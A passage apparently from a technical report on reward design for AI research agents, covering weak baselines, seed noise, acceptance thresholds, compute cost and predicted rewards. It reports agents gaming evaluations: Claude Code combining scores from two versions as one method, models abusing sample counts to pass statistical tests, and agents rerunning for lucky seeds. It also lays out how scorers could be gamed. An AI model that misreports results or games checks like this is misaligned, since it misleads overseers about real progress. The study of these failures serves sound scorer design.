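| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last to first because of better settings and newer ways of preventing overfitting. Melis and colleagues treat a difference of 1.0 as reliable, so the LSTM's lead over NAS is probably real but small. RHN improved less, probably because its inventors had already tuned it well. On a second collection of text, NAS was 3.9 behind the LSTM, which suggests that the automatic search had partly fitted the NAS design to Penn Treebank.

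The results were even worse for recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) examined 26 conference papers that proposed neural networks for this task, and could rerun 12 of the networks. They compared these with older methods, trying 50 combinations of settings for each older method. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, beat 8 of the 12 networks. Adding older machine learning methods, such as linear models, raised the total to 11. The test slightly favours the older methods, because each network had to beat the best of about a dozen. But nearly all the networks ran with settings that their inventors had chosen for the same data.

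Papers can also copy low baseline scores from one another. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, and many papers reported accuracy more than double that of the contrastive loss, a training rule from 2006. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) compared 14 methods from 2006 to 2019, using the same network for each, a 50-step search for each method's settings, and an average of ten training runs. On bird photos, the network trained with the contrastive loss found a correct nearest match 68.1% of the time, more than with any newer method. The best newer method beat it by only 3.7 points on car photos and 3.1 points on product photos. Some of the low published scores seem to come from a 2016 paper that used only a tiny fraction of the available image pairs. Most later papers cited those scores instead of running the old method properly.

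A comparison can be unfair even if both methods have good settings. Researchers use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical solvers, but a standard solver can also run faster at lower accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 76 articles claiming that machine learning had beaten a standard solver, and judged that 60 of them (79%) used a weak baseline. Some compared a fast, less accurate network with a slow, precise solver, while others chose an inefficient solver. They repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, which beat the machine learning method in seven. Articles with fair baselines tended to report smaller gains, so a reward based on the size of the gain would favour weak baselines.

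The study closest to the tasks that agents now work on is about optimizers for language models. Papers have claimed that new optimizers train models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW, the usual choice. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that several of these papers used a standard recipe with a poor learning rate for AdamW. Changing that setting alone made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. The researchers then tuned every optimizer and found that none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon, the optimizer from the nanoGPT speedrun, was among the best on small models, but its advantage shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Another careful study ranked two other optimizers above Muon, perhaps because it used smaller batches of data.

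People probably audit the fields they already suspect, so these rates may be higher than in machine learning as a whole. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) took a wider sample of 36 prediction tasks from studies in Nature, Science, Cell and related journals that each proposed a deep learning method. They had Claude Opus 5 write baselines for each task, with each attempt a single program limited to 30 minutes and no GPU. The median baseline matched or beat the published method on 12 tasks. Across all 36, the median baseline closed 95.5% of the gap between a trivial prediction, such as always guessing the average, and the published score. Not all the programs were simple, since 47 of the 157 that produced a score used PyTorch. Opus also had access to the published score for most tasks, but not to the test answers.

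### ResearchGym

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) compares agents with both a baseline and a published solution. It takes five papers that leading conferences singled out in 2025 and removes the new method from each paper's code, leaving the data, the evaluation program and the baselines. The agent has to invent a method that beats the baselines, usually within 12 to 24 hours on one GPU.

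An agent running on GPT-5 made three attempts at each task, and only one of the 15 attempts beat the strongest baseline. That attempt, at explaining a model's predictions about data that changes over time, also beat the published solution overall. It improved on the baseline by an average of 11.5%, with a 31% gain on one measure and an 8% loss on the other. In further runs, Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the main idea of the missing method, and it still didn't beat the baselines. That suggests it had more trouble carrying out ideas than thinking of them. GPT-5 is over a year old, and newer models would probably do better.

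*ResearchGym* divides the agent's score by the published score, which can make failures look like near successes. In a task on learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the baseline has 86.75% accuracy and the published method has 88.01%. The agent's best run reached 80.42%, a ratio of 0.91, but submitting the baseline unchanged would have scored 0.99. The share-of-a-gap formula would give the agent's run −5.0, but the gap here is so narrow that a chance difference of half a percentage point would change that reward by 0.4. Garikaparthi and colleagues acknowledge that high ratios can hide results below the baseline, so they also report how often agents beat it.

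An agent can also make its method look better by combining scores from different versions of it. On a task that matches images with text, Claude Code ran two versions of its method, one good at finding text for an image and the other at finding images for text. Each scored about 79% in its better direction and 0.1% in the other. The agent reported both high scores as the results of one method, and Garikaparthi and colleagues discarded them.

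### Tuning both sides equally

The most direct remedy is to tune the baseline as thoroughly as the new method. For a fixed task, this is needed only once, but it can take a lot of computing power. Melis and colleagues needed about 1,500 trials to tune one model.

*AI4AI-Bench* (2026) uses a rule that requires fewer resources. Its baseline is the code the agent started from, run for twelve hours on the same hardware as the agent's version and graded by the same program. An agent can't beat this baseline just by using more computing power. But the baseline keeps its original settings, so an agent can still beat it by changing the learning rate.

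Different methods need different settings, so giving both the same ones isn't fair either. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.1 for the optimizer AdamW and 0.6 for another optimizer, Lion. Giving each method the same number of tuning trials is better, but an agent that controls the search could choose a range that excludes the baseline's best values. It could also tune its own method in hundreds of earlier experiments that don't count towards the limit. To prevent this, the scorer should run the baseline's search itself and count every experiment the agent runs.

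The work of Ellington and colleagues suggests using a second agent to build the strongest baseline it can. This can take little effort, though more effort may help. On nine tasks, single attempts closed an average of 88% of the gap, while five hours of repeated attempts closed 96%. With so few tasks, the difference could be due to chance, and the agent also had more information in the longer runs. The second agent would need to earn its reward from the baseline's score, because if both agents shared a reward for the gain over the baseline, the second could increase that reward most by building a bad baseline.

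### Comparing with the best result so far

A scorer can also raise the baseline whenever an agent beats it, much as Bakouch proposes for the speedrun. The first agent to fix a bad learning rate is then rewarded for it, and later agents have to find a different improvement. If the scorer of Si and colleagues had started from the students' 68.8%, the search would have scored a gain of 0.6 points instead of 21.4. Raising the baseline adds little compute per rollout, but successes become rarer, as they have in the speedrun.

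If every new record gets a fixed reward, an agent that has found a 2-point improvement gets more reward by submitting it as ten improvements of 0.2 points. Making the reward proportional to the points gained removes this incentive, because ten small steps then get the same total as one large one. A lucky run can still set a record above the method's typical score, and a slightly better method may then get no reward. The scorer can check for this by repeating each apparent record with new seeds, which takes more compute.

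A strong human result sets a high standard from the start, but few tasks have one. Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 papers and ended up with five tasks. Agents may also remember the human solution or look it up. To make looking it up harder, the team blocked 160 web addresses related to the papers. A published method may still be a weak reference, as with the recommender systems.

Agents can't look up the answer to a question if the work on it is unpublished. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents work on the central question of an unpublished paper, and its authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. Expert grading removes the need for a numerical baseline, but experts can't grade the thousands of rollouts in a training run.

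Where no human result exists, researchers can at least compare the baseline with alternatives. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compares its baseline, a human-designed research agent, with six other agents across 18 tasks, and the baseline scored highest. However, the comparison omits the agent introduced with the benchmark, and the top agents' scores are so close that their order may be due to chance.

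### Testing at a second scale

Testing the best methods on a larger model, as Bakouch also proposes, would show whether their gains shrink with size, as Muon's did. But the computation needed rises quickly. The largest model that Wen, Hall and colleagues trained has about nine times as many parameters as the smallest. If the amount of training text grows in proportion, one run takes about 85 times as much computation. Running the larger test rarely would limit the total computation and give agents fewer chances to fit their methods to it.

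Both methods may need new settings at the larger size, because otherwise a good method could fail from bad tuning. Repeating the search for every optimizer's best settings was impractical for Wen, Hall and colleagues, so they predicted them from the results on smaller models. A full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters improved the loss by at most 0.003 over the predicted settings.

The best optimizer can also depend on the amount of training text. Muon did best when there was a modest amount for the model's size, but two other optimizers overtook it when there was much more. Testing at a second model size isn't enough to reveal a weak baseline, because if AdamW has a poor learning rate at both sizes, a new optimizer can appear to beat it at both.

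## Random variation between training runs

A new method can beat even a well-tuned baseline by luck, because the same code scores differently with different random seeds. If the difference in scores between two methods is no larger than the difference between two runs of the same method, rewarding the higher score mostly rewards luck.

### Where the variation comes from

Scores can change between runs for at least five reasons:

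- Initial weights. Training starts from random numbers.
- Data order. The model sees the training examples in a random order.
- Data splits. A different division of the examples into training and test data gives a different score.
- Hardware. GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding makes the total depend on the order. The same seed can therefore give different results.
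- Small test sets. When there are few questions, one or two lucky answers move the score.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured several sources of variation on five tasks involving images, text and proteins. They changed one source 200 times while holding the others fixed. The data split caused the most variance (the square of the standard deviation). Initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and data order and repeating the automatic search for good settings each had about the same effect as initial weights. The total variation was similar in size to the typical improvement from one published record to the next.

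Many researchers repeat training with new initial weights but keep the same data split. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this does little to make the average result more precise. Even on the task where it helped most, averaging many such runs was only about as precise as averaging two fully independent ones, because the same split affects every run. Randomizing everything except the search for settings worked much better. A hundred runs of this kind took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when every run included the search.

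In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), Jordan trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds. Accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) had found a similar gap of 1.3 points on the same dataset. For most of CIFAR-10's history, the two best methods were less than a point apart.

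Small test sets can add far more noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 points. The models were already trained, so the seed affected only the random choices they made while writing answers. One small DeepSeek model averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across ten seeds. Moving models between five computer clusters changed one model's score by up to 8 points and another's by up to 6. Some of this is probably seed noise that remained after averaging, since five ten-seed averages would typically differ by up to about 4 points by chance.

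Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested models that other groups had trained from the small DeepSeek model with reinforcement learning. The developers of OpenRS had reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, but in the retest its three versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, which is not significantly better than the original. DeepScaleR did improve on the original, scoring 37.0% on AIME 2024 and beating the original by 8 points on the 2025 questions. The researchers recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small.

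### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a scorer trains methods A and B with n separate seeds each, and σ is the standard deviation between runs of a method. The measured difference between their averages will typically miss the true difference by about one standard error:

standard error = √((σ_A² + σ_B²) ÷ n)

A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be luck. For example, *modded nanoGPT WR*, by Yale students, compares ten runs of the old speedrun record with ten runs of the new one. The average losses were 3.27941 and 3.27865, with standard deviations of 0.00145 and 0.00105. The difference is 0.00076, only about 1.3 times its standard error of 0.00057, so it could easily be luck. The reported p-value for the difference is 0.0014, but the losses and standard deviations imply about 0.2. The smaller value fits the probability that the new recipe would do this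 well if its true loss were exactly 3.28. The record is still sound, because the speedrun only requires a loss below 3.28 in less time.

Using the same seeds for both methods can shrink the standard error. If a seed gives both methods good initial weights and a helpful data order, that luck cancels out when the scorer subtracts one score from the other:

standard error with shared seeds = √((σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) ÷ n)

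Here ρ is the correlation between the two methods' scores on the same seed. If ρ is 0.9 and both methods are equally noisy, comparing them on eight shared seeds is as precise as comparing them on 80 separate ones.

Sharing seeds helps less when the methods are very different. Two networks with different structures can't start from the same weights, for instance. Even small changes can destroy the correlation between runs. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that changing one bit of the initial weights can make a network's predictions differ as much as a new seed would, although this depended on how long training lasted.

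Bouthillier and colleagues simulated how often common ways of comparing methods go wrong. In one, researchers run each method once and accept the new one if it wins by a typical published margin. This accepted about 10% of methods that were no better and missed about 75% of those that were meaningfully better. Averaging 50 runs with the same margin cut false acceptances to below 5% but missed about 90% of real improvements, because most were smaller than the margin. More runs help detect small gains only if the scorer also lowers the margin.

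One proposed test measures how often the new method beats the old one across pairs of runs. If the better method wins 75% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about one standard deviation, 29 runs of each method are enough to keep the false positive and false negative rates at 5%.

### Prime Intellect's acceptance rule

In its August study of the speedrun's optimizer track, Prime Intellect accepted a record only if the recipe's average loss over eight runs was below 3.27859, although the target is 3.28. It chose this margin so that a recipe would pass by luck only about once in a thousand tries. The size of the noise follows from these numbers:

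1. The margin is 3.28 − 3.27859 = 0.00141.
2. If a recipe's true loss is exactly 3.28, its average has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being at least 3.09 standard errors too low. One standard error is therefore 0.00141 ÷ 3.09 = 0.00046.
3. The standard error of an eight-run average is σ ÷ √8, so σ is 0.00046 × 2.83 = 0.0013.

The Yale students measured a similar figure, about 0.0014, on the main track. If that were the true figure here too, a recipe at exactly 3.28 would pass about once in 450 tries.

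The margin makes records harder to set. The starting recipe had qualified for the speedrun's leaderboard at 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's test.

Fixing the number of runs also matters, because an agent that can keep adding runs and stop when the result looks good has many chances to pass by luck. For example, if the agent checks after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first pass, a test's false-pass rate rises from 5% to about 19%. In earlier experiments, Prime Intellect saw models abuse the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

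Prime Intellect gave the agents an estimate of the noise that was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise itself, and most of these runs ranked near the top. In 42 of them the agent also discovered that training the same recipe on the same seed gives a slightly different loss because of the hardware, which Prime Intellect had deliberately not mentioned. This effect is much smaller than the difference between seeds, so an agent can detect a small improvement with little compute by comparing two recipes on one seed. Several models redesigned their experiments around this. Doing so probably helped them, but better models may simply be more likely both to measure noise and to find good recipes.

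### What noise does to GRPO

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the average squared advantage is 1 whether the rewards differ because of seed noise or because some recipes are better. As a result, 16 equally good recipes whose rewards differ only by seed noise produce updates as large as 16 recipes that really differ in quality.

Most groups contain both real differences and noise. The table shows the correlation between the advantages and the true quality of the rollouts in a large group.

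| Spread in true quality, compared with the noise in one run | Correlation with one run per rollout | Correlation with eight runs per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One third as large | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| Equally large | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Three times as large | 0.95 | 0.99 |

If the agent can't influence its luck, the errors point in random directions and tend to cancel out over many groups, so noise mostly slows learning. That is still a serious problem when each reward requires training a model, because there may be too few groups for the errors to cancel.

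Averaging eight runs doesn't help in the first row, where there is nothing to learn, because GRPO still makes full-sized updates. *Long-MDR* subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which makes the updates from such a group tiny compared with those from a group with real differences. Another option is to divide by either the standard deviation or the known noise level, whichever is larger. This would also limit the advantages in groups with no real differences.

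### Why rerunning pays

Noise is a bigger problem when an agent can rerun a method and report only the best score. The best of two runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations better than the method's mean score, the best of ten is 1.54 better, and the best of 150 is 2.65 better.

The Yale students' measurements show how much training time a lucky run could save. When they cut 30 of the 1,440 scheduled steps without improving the recipe, the loss rose by 0.00375 and training took 1.64 seconds less. At that rate, a run whose loss is one standard deviation (0.0014) lower by luck could be about 11 steps, or 0.6 seconds, shorter and still reach the same loss. Their whole record saved the same amount of time. The luckiest of 150 runs could be about 30 steps, or 1.6 seconds, shorter.

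An agent rewarded for its best single run would gain more from 150 reruns than from a new method that improves results by two standard deviations. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found automated alignment researchers rerunning experiments in the hope of a lucky result. In Prime Intellect's May experiment, Claude considered trying new seeds for a 3,025-step recipe but dismissed the idea as a lottery.

An agent can also benefit from luck without meaning to. If it tries 150 changes that make no difference, the best one will look just as good as the best of 150 reruns. A fair comparison gives both sides the same number of chances. Si and colleagues did this by comparing their search with generating 80, 160 or 240 ideas and taking the best, so the search's lead probably wasn't due to extra chances. Luck matters little when the gains are large. Their best text-prediction recipe lowered the loss from 3.255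 to 3.141, a drop about 80 times the noise in the speedrun.

A seed that scores well by luck usually has little advantage on new data. Jordan divided the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves and picked the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, those runs were only 0.02 points better than average. Some kinds of training are so unstable that certain runs really do produce better models, but an agent that picks out such a run hasn't found a better training method.

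A pass-or-fail reward based on one run can also favour unstable methods. When the Yale students trained on short passages first and longer ones later, the standard deviation of the loss rose from 0.0014 to 0.0023, though they had too few runs to be sure of the cause. If two recipes both have a true average loss of 3.281 and a run must get below 3.28 to pass, a single run would pass about 24% of the time with the smaller standard deviation and about 33% of the time with the larger one.

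### What the remedies cost

Running every idea many times is reliable but takes a lot of compute. Screening each idea with one run, then retesting the most promising ones on new seeds and counting only the new runs, uses less. The table compares the options for 150 ideas. The third column shows the chance that the best idea wins if it is truly two standard deviations better than the rest. The last column shows how much better the winner looks than it really is if all the ideas are equally good.

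| Procedure | Training runs | Chance of picking the best idea | Overstatement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run each | 150 | 28% | 2.65 |
| One run each, then eight new runs for the top 10 | 230 | 68% | 0.54 |
| One run each, then eight new runs for the top 30 | 390 | 87% | 0.72 |
| Eight runs each | 1,200 | Over 99% | 0.94 |

According to Bakouch, a run on the optimizer track takes 15 to 20 minutes. At that rate, 1,200 runs would take 300 to 400 hours, and 230 would take 58 to 77 hours. Running only the winner eight more times would remove the remaining overstatement.

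About a third of the Yale students' ideas failed clearly in the first run, and most of the rest got eight runs. The stronger models in Prime Intellect's August study added a middle stage, testing borderline ideas on three seeds and using eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. Weaker models gave up on whole families of ideas after one seed.

Screening with shorter runs takes less compute, but the results can be noisier. In Jordan's experiments, the standard deviation was 0.15 points after 64 passes through the training data, 0.19 after 16 and 0.56 after four. Matching the precision of one 64-pass run would take about 14 four-pass runs, or 56 passes in total, which saves little compute. Using 16-pass runs would save more than half, because fewer than two would be needed. These figures don't include the risk that a method does well early in training but badly later.

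Preventing the agent from choosing the seeds requires no extra training runs, since the scorer has to use some seeds anyway. Prime Intellect's agents couldn't change the eight seeds, but every submission used the same eight, so over many attempts an agent could settle on changes that happen to suit them. It would be better to let agents compare changes on the same seeds while they search, which makes the comparisons more precise, and then base the reward on new seeds.

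A scorer can also reward only gains that are too large to be luck, as in Parameter Golf, an OpenAI contest similar to the speedrun. Its rules, on the page *record submissions*, require a new record to lower the loss by at least 0.005, with enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the improvement is real. The 0.005 minimum is about 3.6 times the speedrun's noise. Setting a threshold adds no runs beyond those needed for the test, but small real gains then earn nothing, even though several of them together might pass. The better agents in Prime Intellect's study kept such gains and combined them.

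The threshold also has to allow for repeated attempts. If an agent submits 100 different recipes that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 10%. Lowering Prime Intellect's limit from 3.27859 to about 3.2780 would reduce that chance to one in a thousand.

Penalizing each submission is the only one of these remedies that directly reduces the number of runs. The penalty would have to be large, because after an average result, one more run raises the best score by an average of 0.4 standard deviations, and a smaller penalty would leave rerunning worthwhile. A penalty that large would also discourage an honest agent from checking a doubtful result. Rewarding the average score of a recipe's submissions instead of the best removes the incentive to rerun it and needs no penalty, but an agent could get around this by making a trivial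 change and submitting the recipe as new.

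## Cost, delay and credit for individual decisions

Averaging several runs reduces luck but multiplies a bill that is already large. When Si and colleagues trained a model on their text-prediction task, each update to its weights used 128 ideas, and each idea got eight GPUs for 25 minutes:

128 × 8 × 25 ÷ 60 = 427 GPU-hours per update

Over 68 updates, that comes to about 29,000 GPU-hours. The real total was lower, because programs that crashed stopped early. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the full 29,000 would cost about $58,000.

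All this produced only about 8,700 graded attempts. DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 5.3 million graded mathematics answers, which take moments to check. Grading that many attempts with 25-minute experiments would take about 18 million GPU-hours, or 2,000 GPUs running for a year.

Running the experiments can use most of the compute in training. A GPU can generate text for many rollouts at once, but each experiment needs its own share of a machine. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) used 883 GPU-hours to train a small agent on Kaggle contests. When they replaced the experiments with a language model's predictions of the results, training took 269 GPU-hours, which suggests that the experiments had used about 70% of the total.

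### Why quick programs win

Experiments also vary in how long they take to run, and this can distort what the agent learns. Waiting for the slowest program in each batch leaves machines idle, so many training systems run programs in parallel and update the agent as results come in. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang found that updating this way pushed their agent towards quick, weak programs. In the free-pizza contest, it settled on a simple linear model that ran in under a second, although slower programs scored higher.

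Suppose ten machines keep running a quick program that takes one minute and has an advantage of 0.2, while ten others run a slow program that takes ten minutes and has an advantage of 1. After ten minutes, the training system has 100 results from the quick program and 10 from the slow one. The total push towards the quick program is 100 × 0.2 = 20, and towards the slow one it is 10 × 1 = 10, so training favours the worse program.

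Yang, He-Yueya and Liang multiply each update by the program's duration, then divide by the batch's average duration to keep updates small. Before that division, the totals in the example become 20 and 100, which are in the same ratio as the two advantages.

This correction assumes that the machines stay divided between the two programs. If each machine picks a program at random whenever it becomes free, it will finish equal numbers of both in the long run, and weighting by duration would favour the slow one. The bias toward quick programs would then come only from their results arriving earlier and from slow programs hitting the time limit. In practice, the weighting helped the agent find slower and better methods, though its programs still got quicker on average during training.

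In 2025 Yang, He-Yueya and Liang trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, separately on each of 12 Kaggle contests, which took one to three days per contest on eight GPUs. The trained model beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by an average of 22%, though the results are now mainly of historical interest. The comparison also favored the small model, because its reward was the score on the contest's test data and its reported result was the best of 128 programs by that same score. Claude had to choose its entry without seeing test scores.

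Other researchers avoid the problem by limiting differences in duration, as Si and colleagues did with their fixed 25 minutes. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* sets a 90-second limit and excludes longer rollouts from the update. The agent then gets no penalty for a slow program, but it also never learns that a slow program can be worth running.

### Charging for time

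Tian and Yang want the agent to save time, so they subtract a time penalty from each reward, as on the speedrun. The penalty is the time used multiplied by the reward rate, which is the reward that good programs earn per second. The rate starts at zero and changes during training. The table shows how the rate affects the choice between a program that scores 0.70 in 10 seconds and one that scores 0.80 in 40 seconds.

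| Reward rate per second | Quick program | Slow program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.005 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 0.07 | 0 | −2.00 |

The quick program scores higher once the rate exceeds about 0.0033. If these were the only two programs, the best possible rate would be 0.70 ÷ 10 = 0.07, and the agent would learn to write the quick one every time.

The two methods have opposite aims, although Sherry Yang worked on both. Duration weighting is meant to stop running time from affecting which program the agent prefers, so it would favour the program that scored 0.80. The reward-rate method counts running time against a program.

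Penalizing time makes sense when quick attempts leave time for more improvements. But the reward rate adds up the scores of separate programs, and four programs that each score 0.70 are not four times as useful as one to someone who needs a single good model. Unlike in GRPO, adding a constant to every score can also change which program is preferred. If the scorer recorded these results as negative errors, −0.30 and −0.20, the slow program would have the higher reward rate.

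Given the same total time, Tian and Yang's agent scored 19.2% better on average on MLE-bench's 22 easiest contests than an agent trained without the charge. This average excludes the contests with the largest and smallest improvements and combines percentage changes in different measures.

The paper's example, from a contest to identify who wrote horror stories, shows no trade-off between speed and error. The agent trained with the penalty wrote a program that took 5 seconds and had an error of 0.469, while the other agent's program took 13 seconds and had an error of 0.727.

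### One number for hundreds of decisions

Even a prompt and accurate reward is a single number, and a rollout can contain hundreds of decisions. Suppose 200 decisions affect the final score equally and independently. Each explains 0.5% of the variation in rewards, so its correlation with the reward is about 0.07. Distinguishing one decision's effect from chance would take about 800 rollouts, or 2,700 GPU-hours if each rollout used as much GPU time as in Si and colleagues' experiments. The same rollouts would also provide evidence about the other 199 decisions, but only if the agent faced the same choices each time, which is unlikely in research.

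*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment methods, describes the problem as harder for agents than for models that only reason. Credit can be assigned by comparing individual steps instead of judging the whole rollout, but those comparisons are noisy. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes the two kinds of credit, using the model's uncertainty at each step to set the proportions. The method needs no extra rollouts, and it raised success rates on simulated household tasks and online shopping. Those tasks are much shorter and cheaper to run than machine learning research, so the method may not work as well for research.

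A simpler approach is to give intermediate rewards. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang give a failed program −10, plus 0.1 for each stage it completes, such as loading the data. To detect these stages, a separate copy of the language model adds lines to the program that print messages such as "loaded data", and the scorer searches the output for them. The agent being trained doesn't add these lines itself, because it could learn to print the messages without doing the work.

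This partial credit matters most when every program fails. With GRPO, the agent learns nothing from four failures that all score −10, but if they score −10, −9.9, −9.7 and −9.5, it learns to get further. Once one program works, the differences among the failures have little effect on the advantages. For example, rewards of −10, −9.9, −9.5 and 0.5 produce advantages of −0.62, −0.60, −0.51 and +1.73.

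Intermediate rewards introduce an error of their own by rewarding a model for completing a step, whether or not the step was useful. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* gives up to 0.1 for using the right reasoning format, 0.3 for a valid submission, and the remaining 0.6 for passing the median and the three medal thresholds. A valid file of random guesses could therefore score 0.4 out of 1. Baronio and colleagues had a worse version of this problem when they rewarded a model for writing kernels that compiled.

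### Learning from old experiments

Developers can avoid running new experiments by training an agent to imitate records of old ones. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* tested this with 60 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 working on Kaggle contests. Imitation didn't change the medal rates of the two smaller models, but it raised the largest model's from 13.6% to 22.7%.

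The skills also transferred poorly. On another set of contests, with different agent software, the largest model's share of valid submissions fell from 71.0% before imitation to 17.7% after it. Imitation can teach an agent to follow another model's routine without teaching it to recover from its own mistakes. The 350 records in *RSI-Prime* worked better, perhaps because Zheng, Ye and colleagues had filtered them by outcome.

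Logs also reflect the preferences of the person or program that made them. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Research Preference Models* that their logs came from a search that kept building on programs with good early scores. Those programs had more chances to lead to an excellent result, so the logs make ideas that start slowly look worse than they are.

### Smaller tasks and shorter runs

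Experiments also take less time if the datasets are tiny. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, language models turned 60 real contests into 848 artificial ones with 50 to 200 examples each. For each one, they invented a scenario, generated data whose answers follow a hidden rule plus noise, and ran simple methods to set the medal thresholds. Shrinking the real datasets would have made the original leaderboards meaningless. The average program took 14 seconds, compared with 196 on the real contests, which made GRPO training practical.

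Training on the artificial contests raised medal rates on 22 real contests by up to 101%, but the medal counts are small. The three models went from three medals to five, from four to five, and from three to six, so some of the improvement could be luck.

Tiny datasets add noise and change which methods work. A program that is right 80% of the time will typically score about 6 points too high or too low on a hidden test of 50 examples. Large neural networks often do badly with 100 training examples, so an agent could learn to avoid them even where they would work best. The agent could also learn what kinds of rules language models tend to invent.

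Another way to save time is to keep the real task but run a shorter experiment. Foster and colleagues let an agent run small pilot experiments before choosing between two versions of a program. The table shows how often the agent picked the version that led to the better result; choosing at random would score 50%.

| Evidence used | Better version chosen |
|---|---|
| Reading the code and past results, one model | 65–67% |
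| Reading, with three models' reasoning combined | 69.4% |
| Pilot experiments, 5 minutes | 78.5% |
| Pilot experiments, 30 minutes | 82.8% |
| Pilot experiments, 4 hours | 84.0% |

Five minutes of pilot experiments helped far more than extra reading, and a few more hours of experiments added little. In full 24-hour searches, five-minute pilots raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.729, where 1 matches the best published result. The 24 hours included the time spent on pilots. Searches with pilots reached 0.684 after about 15 hours.

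Pilot runs give misleading results when they leave out something the method depends on. The agents often used less data in their pilots, which made their choices less reliable. Dropping the learning-rate schedule, which changes the size of updates during training, had the same effect, as did simplifying data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training data. Shortening training and leaving out ensembles did less harm. If the reward came from a short run, the agent would learn to write methods that do well early in training, including some that later fall behind.

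### Predicting the result

Researchers can skip an experiment if a model predicts its result well enough. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested whether frontier models can predict how an idea will change a program's score. They collected 288 ideas for eight Kaggle contests, ran each once, and showed five models the code and the proposed change. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the real changes, which makes them about as informative as one real run when the noise is as large as the true differences between ideas.

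All five models underestimated large changes. For an improvement of two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. This wouldn't matter much in GRPO, which ignores the overall scale of rewards. The uneven accuracy is more serious. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94% of the variation on a contest about toxic comments but only 39% on one about dog breeds, where it expected one change to make the program much worse and the program got much better.

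An accurate prediction can also reproduce the scorer's flaws. One idea for the pizza contest was to use the leaked column that names the sender. Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96 standard deviations, and the actual improvement was 2.75. An agent rewarded based on that prediction would learn to exploit the leak without running anything.

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues used predictions as the reward in training and worked out what the errors do:

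predicted reward = real reward + bias + noise

Noise varies at random, so smaller updates reduce its effect. Bias is an error that remains after averaging, such as a tendency to overrate complicated programs. It limits how good the agent can become, however long it trains.

To reduce both errors, they also ran the programs in about 10% of the groups. They used these results to adjust the predicted scores and gave the real results more weight when the predictions were poor. The table shows results for an agent with nine billion parameters on contests it hadn't trained on.

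| Reward used in training | GPU-hours | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 9.6 |
| Real results | 1,174 | 18.8 |
| Predictions only | 330 | 16.1 |
| Predictions, 10% real results and corrections | 349 | 21.6 |

Mixing in the real results without the corrections reached only 16.8, so the corrections were important. The paper's theory gives a reason for corrected predictions to match real results but not to beat them, so part of their lead over real results may be luck. The correction can stretch or squeeze the predicted scores but not reverse their order. If the predictor ranks a bad program above a good one, the agent can learn the right order only from the groups with real runs.

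Predictions are safer for choosing which programs to run, because the reward still comes from a real experiment. A wrong prediction may cause the agent to miss a good idea, but the agent doesn't get rewarded for a bad one. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, built an agent that predicts first and then runs the most promising programs. It reached its results six times faster than agents that ran everything, and scored 6% higher.

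*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on about 497,000 logged runs to predict a program's output, including its error messages and score. The model was right for 77.9% of new programs on contests it had trained on, but only 53.3% on three contests it hadn't. It was worst at predicting which programs would run out of time, the kind of failure that takes the longest. The search ran a program for real when the model's prediction was uncertain or was a new best score. This cut the time spent on real runs by 30–40% without clearly lowering the final results.

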